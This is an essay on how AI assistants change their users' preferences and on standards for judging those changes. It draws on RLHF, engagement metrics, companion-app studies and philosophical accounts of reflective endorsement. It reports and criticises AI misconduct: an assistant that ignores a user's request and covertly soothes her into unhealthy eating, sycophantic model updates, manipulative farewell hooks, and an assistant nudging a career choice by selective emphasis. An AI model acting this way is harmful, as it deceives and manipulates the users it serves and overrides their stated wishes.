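# How to judge the preferences that AI assistants shape in their users

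## How an AI assistant can change what its user wants

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people can ask in ordinary language to answer questions, draft letters, plan meals or order groceries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines such a system as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, "in line with the user's expectations". This definition treats those expectations as settled, but someone who consults an assistant every day about food, work or a marriage may come to want different things, partly because of the assistant.

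Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argued that researchers had neglected how AI systems change their users' preferences. AI systems change what people do, and what people do changes what they like, so a system built to satisfy preferences also helps to shape them. They called for psychologists, computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers to work together, under the name "Preference Science", to determine how AI systems change preferences and which changes are acceptable. Most of their examples came from recommender systems, the programs that choose the next song or video. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most methods for training and evaluating language models, the text-producing systems inside assistants, still do not model changing preferences.

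### The case of Alice

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to show why such changes are hard to judge. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

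In this example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. It ignores her original request and supports her routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly content and approves of the influence that freed her from guilt. But when she made the original request, she would have found this outcome horrifying and called the influence manipulative.

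### Belief, mood, preference and value

Alice may have changed in several ways, and the story leaves open which. Her beliefs may have changed, if she used to think that three burgers a week would raise her blood pressure and now thinks they won't. Her mood may have changed, if she opens the app anxious and closes it calm, though the calm may wear off by morning. A change in preference would show when someone offers her a salad and a burger at the same price and she picks the burger, where she once would have picked the salad. A change in values is more fundamental. Perhaps she used to believe that she owed it to her children to look after her body, and now believes that a life spent watching one's diet is badly spent.

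Beliefs are about how the world is and can be true or false, while preferences and values are about how a person wants the world to be. Franklin and colleagues use the psychological terms "cognitive" for the first kind and "conative" for the second. They also note that a desire has a single object while a preference compares alternatives, so a person can desire a burger and still prefer the salad. Their definition of preference is looser and covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking, including habits and emotional reactions. For judging assistants, it is easier to use the narrower sense of a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, because a passing mood then doesn't count as a new preference.

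In practice the kinds overlap. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Those who had talked to the AI also rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Some of the shift in preference may therefore come from learning that the AI was better than they had thought.

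How one judges a change in what a user wants depends partly on whether her beliefs or her values changed. If Alice eats burgers only because she now has a false belief about her blood pressure, a good doctor could quickly undo the change by correcting that belief, but if her values have changed, the doctor's facts may not affect what she wants. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", which is convenient for a formal model but doesn't separate these two cases.

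People's preferences are also hard to measure. Economists often infer them from choices ("revealed" preferences), while others ask people directly ("stated" preferences). Alice's burger order is equally consistent with preferring burgers and with preferring salad but lacking the willpower to choose it that day. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that observers cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone without some assumption about how rational that person is. Stated preferences can also mislead, because people misreport them and the wording of a question affects the answer.

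People also have preferences about their preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Alice expressed one when she told the assistant to refuse her future requests, because she was favoring one of her wants over another. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences from preferences about how one's preferences change. For example, Alice might be glad to lose her taste for salad by trying better burgers, but object to losing it through a campaign of reassurance that she never noticed.

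### How an assistant shifts preferences

Franklin and colleagues propose a framework in which three things shape preferences: the surroundings in which a person chooses, what the person finds easy to do, and what the person has done before. An assistant influences all three. If Alice asks one what to have for dinner, it returns perhaps three suggestions out of thousands. If all of them come from delivery apps, the assistant has excluded cooking before she compares any options. Its descriptions also influence her choice, since it can call the same burger "a treat after a hard day" or "a lapse from your plan".

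An assistant can also change what a user wants by arguing. It can tell Alice, perhaps correctly, that the evidence against her favourite meal is weaker than she feared. People object least to this route, although how persuasive an argument is depends partly on who seems to be making it. Gabriel and colleagues collect research showing that people accept claims more readily from speakers they consider trustworthy and knowledgeable, and expect the same to be true of assistants, whose fluency is likely to lead users to overestimate their knowledge.

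An assistant can also change what Alice wants without making an argument, by validating her feelings. When it tells her that her feelings make sense and that she is being too hard on herself, she feels less pressure to change her diet. With repetition, she gradually becomes attached to the assistant, valuing the conversations for themselves and giving more weight to what comes out of them. In a second study, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share who would choose a human, which was a separate question, fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Nearly all of the change came from people whom the researchers had assigned to personal or open-ended conversation; among those assigned to impersonal topics, the preference for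 AI fell by 1.2 percentage points. The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy, the more likely that participant was to choose AI at the end of the study.

Because topics were randomly assigned, the study provides good evidence that personal conversation changed the preference. The evidence about validation is weaker because the researchers did not vary it, and people who were already warming to the AI may have confided more and so received more validation. All the preferences were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group without an assistant.

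Habit changes preferences less noticeably. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before the preference that seems to explain it. Alice orders fast food through the assistant because it is quick, and by the fortieth order she has come to like having it on Tuesdays.

Personal memory, the store of facts that an assistant keeps about a user between conversations, can strengthen any of these effects because it lets the assistant tailor its suggestions and comfort to that user. It can also hold a person to an old preference. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether language models adjust when a user's known preference becomes doubtful or when the user revises it. Models tend to keep relying on the history anyway. For example, an assistant might keep bringing up a woman's love of savoury food after her tastes have changed. The test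 covers only the models' replies, so it doesn't show whether users' tastes stop changing as a result. For Alice, a great deal would depend on whether the assistant first retrieved her original request or her last ten orders.

### Where approval enters the training

All of this can happen even if the developer doesn't want Alice to eat badly. The usual training method rewards replies that people approve of. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form of this method, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into one that follows instructions.

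1. Forty contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors then compared several replies to the same prompt and ranked them. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the preference model (they call it a reward model), to predict which reply a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model produced new replies, the preference model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring replies became more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning.

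The scores in the second step usually rest on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the preference model gives reply A the score a and reply B the score b, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training moves the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made, so the scores summarize what those people approved of. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any wider notion of "human values".

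Developers can also train an assistant on its users' own reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conversations with Meta's assistant to train a model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They then added this prediction to the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the heart score its heaviest weight, hearts in a live test rose by 28%, while the helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. Developers do not always include predicted user reactions in the reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's social chat characters, which are companions more than assistants, with a main reward based on annotators' rankings of how engaging each reply was. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only to select training examples.

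User approval can also influence a model after training, when the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The model was so sycophantic, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions, that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

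The assistant in Alice's story goes further than these methods, so conclusions drawn from her case should be cautious. It was trained for her own satisfaction over a long period, whereas the contractors of 2022 judged single replies, mostly to other people's prompts, and did not have to live with the results. Carroll and colleagues still see a similarity, because in both cases the judgement comes from someone whom the reply may already have flattered or persuaded. At no step does anyone ask what the user would have wanted if the assistant had never replied.

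### Four verdicts on one assistant

Judged by satisfaction, Alice's assistant does well. She enjoys her meals and the conversations, and would presumably give them a thumbs-up.

Her retrospective endorsement supports the same conclusion, but it is a separate consideration. Endorsement here means approving of the influence, and a person can enjoy the burgers while resenting how she came to like them. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that the final Alice approves, but they do not say whether she would still approve after learning that the assistant soothed her because soothing had scored well in training.

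Under a process standard, the change is judged by how the assistant changed Alice's mind, and this counts against the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health while it also pursues engagement, which they class as influence by concealment. Alice's assistant looks much the same. She asked for help with her diet and got something optimised for her contentment, apparently without being told. If the assistant had said openly that it thought her worries excessive, shown her sound evidence and left the decision to her, most process standards would have accepted the change, even if she had ended up ordering the same burger.

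Under a substantive standard, whether the change was good depends on how Alice fares. She already had health problems, and if the fast food makes them worse, the change is bad even if she is content and the assistant was candid with her. If instead her anxiety about food was harming her more than the food ever did, the change might be good by the same standard, even if the assistant brought it about by stealth.

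Satisfaction and retrospective endorsement both rely on Alice's approval, which the assistant helped to produce. The other standards avoid this problem, but under them someone other than Alice as she is now decides whether her new preference is acceptable. When an assistant changes what a person wants, should we judge the change by how satisfied the person is, by what they would endorse on reflection, by how the influence worked, or by a standard that holds whether or not they approve?

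## The case for judging assistants by satisfaction and use

Alice enjoys her burgers and her talks with the assistant, and people who would judge assistants by satisfaction and use see no reason to overrule her. Their view rests on what economists call consumer sovereignty, the idea that the person who uses a product is the authority on whether it serves her. Alice knows how much her worry about food was hurting her, how tired she is at seven in the evening and what she would otherwise have done with the time, while the developer knows almost none of this.

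Her choices count as evidence too. She could close the app, ring her sister or cook, so when she keeps talking to the assistant she shows that she values the conversation more than the alternatives. This is the reasoning behind revealed preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) criticises it but also describes it as ubiquitous in online platforms' models of their users.

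Evidence from users' behaviour is cheap and plentiful. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They turned to users' behaviour partly because paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

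Defenders also worry about who would decide which influences are good if users didn't, since people want very different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some people wanted the AI to act like a human, and others objected to that. The percentages are rough because the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers writing whatever came to mind. Still, this much disagreement makes it harder to justify holding every assistant to one account of a good influence, whereas a thumbs-up lets each user apply their own.

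Finally, users can leave an assistant that serves them badly, so its maker has a commercial reason to improve it even if no ethicist objects. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. If this is right, continued use is evidence that an assistant serves its users well.

### What the measures record

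Satisfaction measures rely on explicit judgements from users. The simplest uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, and the company can then compute the share of ratings that are positive. That share covers only the replies that users chose to rate. Chai asked users to rate 5% of its replies from one to four stars. Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were four stars, which makes it hard to tell a good reply from a very good one.

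In a side-by-side choice, a person sees two replies to the same message and picks one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that this leaves out why she picked it, how strongly she felt, and whether she was thinking of herself or of what would be good for everyone.

Engagement metrics need no judgement from the user at all. Irvine and colleagues define the main ones precisely. Mean conversation length is the number of messages that users send, divided by the number of conversations:

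mean conversation length = total user messages / number of conversations

A few very long sessions can raise the mean session length a lot. For example, three conversations of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean of 18. Some companies measure session length in minutes instead. The retry rate is the fraction of replies that users ask the chatbot to redo. Day-X retention is the fraction of users who come back on the Xth day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on 1 June and 120 of them chat on 1 July, day-30 retention is 12%.

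An A/B test compares two versions of a product on any of these measures. The company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B, then compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version.

Irvine and colleagues ran many such tests on a small language model, primitive by today's standards. They trained a second model to score replies, had the chatbot write several candidates for each turn, and sent the user the one with the highest score. Scoring replies by whether the user was likely to keep talking made conversations 23.6% longer than with no scoring and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. Scoring them by whether the user was likely to accept the reply without a retry made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A company that looked only at session length would have picked the version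 that kept fewer of its users. Engagement also depends on things other than the quality of a reply, such as speed, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

### What companies say they optimise for

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks. It says it cares more about whether users leave "having done what [they] came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI gives no figures in the post and doesn't say how much weight it gives each measure when it trains or releases a model.

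In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the same announcement, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said advertisements would not influence the answers, which it says it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* notes that paying by the click ties revenue to engagement, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort". None of this shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations, but a company that earns money each time someone views an advertisement has a reason to want more conversations.

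Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, gives this incentive as a reason to keep advertisements out of its product. Its *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) argues that neither the time people spend with Claude nor how often they return is necessarily aligned with being helpful, since the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic has an interest in drawing this contrast, but the two companies do differ over return visits, which OpenAI counts as evidence that its product is useful.

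### When use rises and benefit falls

Kleinberg and colleagues show how use could mislead even a company that wanted only to make its users happy. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. For each item, the person also gives up something worth W that she could have been doing instead. They built the model for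 feeds of posts and videos, but one exchange with an assistant can stand for one item.

A session then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, she gains v − W from each. Afterwards the impulsive self may keep her there for another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average, and each of those costs her W. This gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

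expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose the time Alice spends on each exchange is worth 1 to her, a useful exchange is worth 2, and q is 0.8. A developer then makes the replies leave her wanting more, perhaps by ending each one with a teasing question, and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Expected exchanges per session | Net benefit to Alice on reflection |
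|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| above 0.83 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Alice's use nearly doubles while her benefit falls by four-fifths. The developer can't detect this from session length, because the average session would also have lasted eight exchanges if the developer had instead made the replies interesting for longer, raising q to 0.875 and leaving p at zero. Alice would then have gained 8 from the average session instead of 2.

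Moreishness isn't always bad, though. If the livelier replies are also worth more to her, so that v rises from 2 to 2.5 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, her benefit goes up from 5 to 6.5. If both keep rising at the same rate, her benefit peaks when p is about 0.55 and then falls, going below 5 once p passes 0.8. Whether longer sessions benefit her therefore depends on what the developer changed to get them.

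The table also weakens the argument from exit. Alice leaves only when her expected benefit drops below zero. At a moreishness of 0.8, she gets a fifth of the benefit she could have had and still comes back. A competitor offering her the full benefit of 5 might attract her, but she would have to notice the difference, and she might have to give up an assistant that remembers months of her life.

A defender can object that Kleinberg and colleagues settle the dispute by assuming that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That assumption isn't obviously right. Alice's guilt about food presumably came from her reflective side, and it may have been excessive. The model also keeps her tastes fixed, apart from the chance that she loses interest during a session, so it can represent an assistant that wastes her evening but not one that changes what she considers a waste.

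### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement and considered preference differ in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

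Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.) But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's internal A/B tests had already found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so on politics it was holding people's attention with tweets they said they wanted less of.

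Both differences are small, and the overall one favours the algorithm, so the results don't suggest that engagement ranking makes users miserable. They do show that a good average can hide a particular kind of content for which use and satisfaction diverge. For an assistant, that might be conversations about health or relationships.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new selection contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People liked the new feed better, but it may also have confirmed what they already believed. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also answered at a single point in time, so the study can't show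 whether either ranking changed their preferences.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Conversation offers a sharper test, because a person who says goodbye has said what she wants to do next. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in six companion apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say that it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none. The classification is fairly strict, since its most common category includes lines like "You're leaving already?", which some people would take as ordinary friendliness.

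To test whether such lines work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes, say goodbye, and receive a randomly assigned reply. When the companion simply said goodbye back, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this hook's effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Anger contributed to the extra messages people sent after all the manipulative replies. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hook didn't enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than those who got a plain goodbye.

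Another experiment gives mixed support to the claim that badly served users leave. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of these farewells from an imaginary app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. A plain goodbye scored 45.6. A companion that grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go scored 73.8, so a company that tried this might well lose customers. The "one more thing" hook, the tactic that held people longest, scored 43.0, statistically no different from the plain goodbye, even though people rated it as more manipulative.

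A defender might answer that if people notice a hook and don't mind it, losing a minute and a half does them little harm. That seems fair for a single evening, and the experiment measured what people said they would do about an imaginary app, not whether they left a real one. De Freitas and colleagues also chose companion apps over general assistants like ChatGPT because companion apps sell emotional attachment, so the rates in their audit shouldn't be applied to assistants. Still, the experiments damage the case for judging assistants by use, because engagement rose when enjoyment didn't, and people showed no sign of leaving over it.

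### Better measures of satisfaction

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and still hold that the user is the judge. They can reply that it counts against engagement metrics, or against asking people too soon. A company could ask users the next morning whether the conversation was worth their time, or a month later whether the advice had helped. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised better measures of "real-world usefulness over the long term".

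This reply is largely convincing, and asking people seems better than watching what they do. In the worked example, asking Alice the next morning would distinguish the eight-exchange session worth 8 to her from the one worth 2. Her return visits would be a poorer guide, because she keeps returning until almost all of the benefit has gone. In the companion study, enjoyment ratings showed that the extra minutes brought no extra pleasure, which message counts could not have shown.

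But asking later means the data is no longer cheap and plentiful, which was part of satisfaction's appeal. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, and Irvine and colleagues call even retention expensive to measure, since the same users have to stay with the same chatbot throughout. Someone also has to choose when to ask and how to word the question. If Alice is delighted on Tuesday night and regretful on Wednesday morning, a company that counts only Wednesday's answer has chosen to trust her regret over her delight.

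Waiting longer to ask Alice whether she is satisfied also doesn't address a change in what she wants. In Carroll and colleagues' story, the assistant learned to soothe her because it was trained for her satisfaction over a long period. She is content when the developer asks after a month, and she may be more content after a year, because the assistant has had longer to influence her. Even if her ratings are sincere, stable and well considered, they don't show whether she would accept how she came to give them. To find out, the developer would have to tell her how the assistant came to soothe her and ask whether she approves, which would measure her endorsement rather than her satisfaction.

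## The case for judging assistants by what users endorse on reflection

Suppose the developer does tell Alice how the assistant came to soothe her, and gives her a week to think about it. If she is angry at the end of the week, people who judge assistants by reflective endorsement conclude that the influence was bad, however much she enjoyed the burgers. If she says she is happier without the guilt and wouldn't want it any other way, they accept the influence.

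Many critics of ratings and engagement metrics favor reflective endorsement because it lets them correct a user's verdict without substituting their own. If Alice's thumbs-up doesn't settle whether an assistant served her well, a doctor or a developer could decide for her, but they don't live with the results and may care about different things. For example, she might reasonably accept a somewhat shorter life with less worry in it. Under reflective endorsement, Alice corrects her own verdict after learning facts she lacked and taking more time to think.

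The position also fits how people judge ordinary influences. A friend who keeps taking a reluctant woman to the opera until she loves it has changed her tastes, and on reflection she will usually be grateful. She might feel differently if she learned that the opera house had paid the friend for every ticket. Her enjoyment of the music could be the same in both cases, so a satisfaction score would not show the difference.

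### Wanting to have a want

The philosophical version of this idea usually starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which separated wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. Alice's craving for a burger is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order one. But people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A therapist might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, accordingly defines a person's "will" as the desire that produces action, and a "second-order volition" as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. The meta-preference Alice expressed when she told the assistant to refuse her future orders was a second-order volition.

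Frankfurt compares two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The first wants to act on his desire to abstain, and can say without contradiction that the force moving him isn't his own. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Only the first lacks the will he wants to have. Similarly, two people who each talk to a companion app for three hours a night produce the same engagement metrics, but one of them may wish she didn't want to talk to it.

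The difficulty is that this test looks only at how a person's desires fit together now. Before the assistant soothed her, Alice resembled the unwilling addict. On a bad evening she ordered the burger and wished she hadn't given in to the craving. The assistant ended the conflict by weakening her objection to the craving, so she now has the will she wants. Frankfurt noticed something close to this when he wrote that a person can feel the lack of free will when she realizes that her will matches her second-order volitions only by happy chance and not through her own doing. But Alice isn't aware of this, and whether she would mind depends on what she thinks of how her desire came about.

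### How the want came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman made the way a person came to have a desire central to his account of personal autonomy. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her self-reflection must also not have been inhibited by something like hypnosis, and it must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it in a variety of conditions, knowing how it arose.

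The two versions can give different results for Alice. When she made her original request, she would have resisted the soothing if she had noticed it, because in Carroll and colleagues' story she would have called it manipulative at that time. A year later, she may learn everything and feel no alienation. The change therefore fails the 1991 version, if that version is read as a question about her at the time of the request, but it may pass the 2009 version.

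Christman's question about alienation also concerns the preference, and people can keep a preference while condemning the influence that produced it. A pianist whose father bullied her into practising may love the piano and still think he treated her badly. A developer who asks only "Are you glad you want this now?" therefore doesn't learn whether its method was acceptable, and has to ask about the influence separately.

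### Better off by whose judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler applied a similar idea to public policy. They defended steering people by changing how their options appear, such as putting fruit before cake in a canteen, as long as this makes people better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant often arranges options too, so the same criterion is easy to apply to it. When it offers Alice three dinners, it should list first the one she would judge best for herself.

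The economist Robert Sugden replied, in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), that this leaves open which of a person's judgements counts, since a man who takes the cake at lunch has also made a judgement. A planner who calls that choice a mistake is favouring what the man says on other occasions, such as when he makes a New Year's resolution. Sugden saw little evidence that people generally regard such lapses as failures they want someone to correct. He had already argued, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), that economists who correct people's choices for error imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and assume that this agent has settled preferences.

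Sunstein answered in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018) by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people know where they want to go and a nudge helps them get there, as a satnav does. In the second, they have a self-control problem and would welcome help with it. In the third, they would be content with either of two outcomes, or would come to prefer whichever one the nudge produced. Sunstein accepts that in this third case his criterion gives no unique answer without further work.

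Alice had a self-control problem when she made her original request, and a year later she prefers what the assistant led her to. A canteen probably doesn't change many people's preferences in this way, but an assistant that someone confides in every evening could do it often. Sunstein's concession therefore matters more for assistants than for his own examples. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead proposes giving people as much opportunity as possible to get whatever they may turn out to want, including things they don't want yet. An assistant that followed him would keep home cooking on Alice's list and let her choose. That seems a good rule for what to include, but the assistant still has to decide which option to list first.

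### When to ask

Supporters of reflective endorsement also have to decide when the user's approval counts. Suppose Dana intends to turn down an offer from an accountancy firm to become an actor, and in January she asks an assistant to help her plan. The assistant never tells her anything false, but over six months it brings up rent or unemployment among actors in almost every conversation, becomes warmer whenever she mentions the firm, and rarely asks about the plays she is in. By July she wants the accountancy job, and she accepts the offer.

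Prior endorsement is the approval a user gives before the influence begins. If someone had asked Dana in January, she would probably have welcomed hard facts about actors' incomes and rejected a campaign to wear her down. The great advantage of this answer is that the assistant had no chance to shape it. But Dana would have given it without the facts that might properly change her mind, and people seldom foresee the form an influence will take. If she had said "be honest with me", it is unclear whether that would have meant agreeing to forty reminders about rent.

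In April, while the conversations are under way, Dana could give concurrent endorsement. She can object to any message she reads, so her not objecting is some evidence that she endorses it. But she sees only one message at a time. Each reminder about rent is sensible by itself, and she would notice the pattern only if she read months of transcripts together.

A year after taking the job, Dana likes her colleagues and says that the assistant saved her from a mistake. This is retrospective endorsement. She now knows how accountancy turned out, which she couldn't have known in January, but she doesn't know how acting would have turned out. If the assistant had pushed her toward acting, she might now be out of work, living in a shared house, and just as grateful. In that case, her gratitude doesn't show that either influence was better, which is the problem Sunstein conceded.

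Informed hypothetical endorsement is what Dana would say if she read all the transcripts, talked to some working actors, learned why the assistant favoured the firm and thought it over without pressure. She might find out that the people who ranked replies during training liked cautious advice. She might then decide that the caution was right, or say that the assistant had weighed her options for her while she believed she was doing it herself. This is the most defensible meaning of "on reflection", because it makes up for her ignorance in January and her narrow view in April.

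Dana's actual answers are then best treated as evidence about this hypothetical answer. What she said in January is especially good evidence about which methods she would accept, because the assistant hadn't yet influenced her. What she says a year into the job is better evidence about what the work is like for her. If the two answers conflict, neither shows by itself which should prevail.

### Reliance and engagement in Claude's constitution

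Anthropic has written a standard of this kind into *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its assistant, Claude, to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that goes against a person's genuine interest, and it defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection".

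Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude for a piece of code. Claude can simply write it if she doesn't want to learn how, but the same help might serve her badly if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. In that case, Claude would be inferring what she would endorse from what she said earlier. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

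On engagement, Anthropic compares an assistant to a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing. It observes that we return to such friends because they add value to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is close to the difference between the two users of a companion app, one of whom wishes she didn't want to go back.

Other passages resemble Christman's test. Anthropic treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude expects a person would be upset to learn how it was trying to influence them. It also defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to "if they understood what was happening".

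A passage on personal autonomy covers Dana's case. When someone decides on a risky personal venture, Anthropic allows Claude to express concern but wants it to respect that the decision is theirs. A frank talk in January about actors' incomes would do both, but forty reminders would not respect Dana's decision, and Dana might well be upset to read them one after another.

The document sets other standards besides endorsement. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing and to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone, by which flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. Claude can apply those judgements without asking whether a particular user agrees. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", as Alice does every evening with her assistant. Claude would need one of the other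 standards to object to that assistant, and if it used the standard about reflection, it would have to guess what Alice would say. The document states intentions, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them.

### When the assistant shapes the reflection

Dana might reflect in the same app by asking the assistant whether it pushed her towards the firm. It might then give her a kind and fluent account of how she made up her own mind.

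A personalised AI adviser, which would learn a user's values and help her live by them, could change the values it is supposed to describe. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this the Interference Problem. People tend to give machines undue authority, and a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about herself, which then comes true. If the adviser tells Dana that she has always wanted security above all, she may begin to want it above all. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly or who are isolated and impressionable.

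Part of Lang's answer is that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and families already influence what people value, and that an adviser with no influence would be useless. This shows that outside influence alone can't disqualify a person's reflection, since otherwise nobody could endorse anything. But it doesn't help to tell a good influence on that reflection from a bad one. Lang also suggests that users choose how strongly the adviser may influence them, with restraint as the default. But he concedes that users would struggle to predict how a personalised system will affect them, so their consent might not be well informed.

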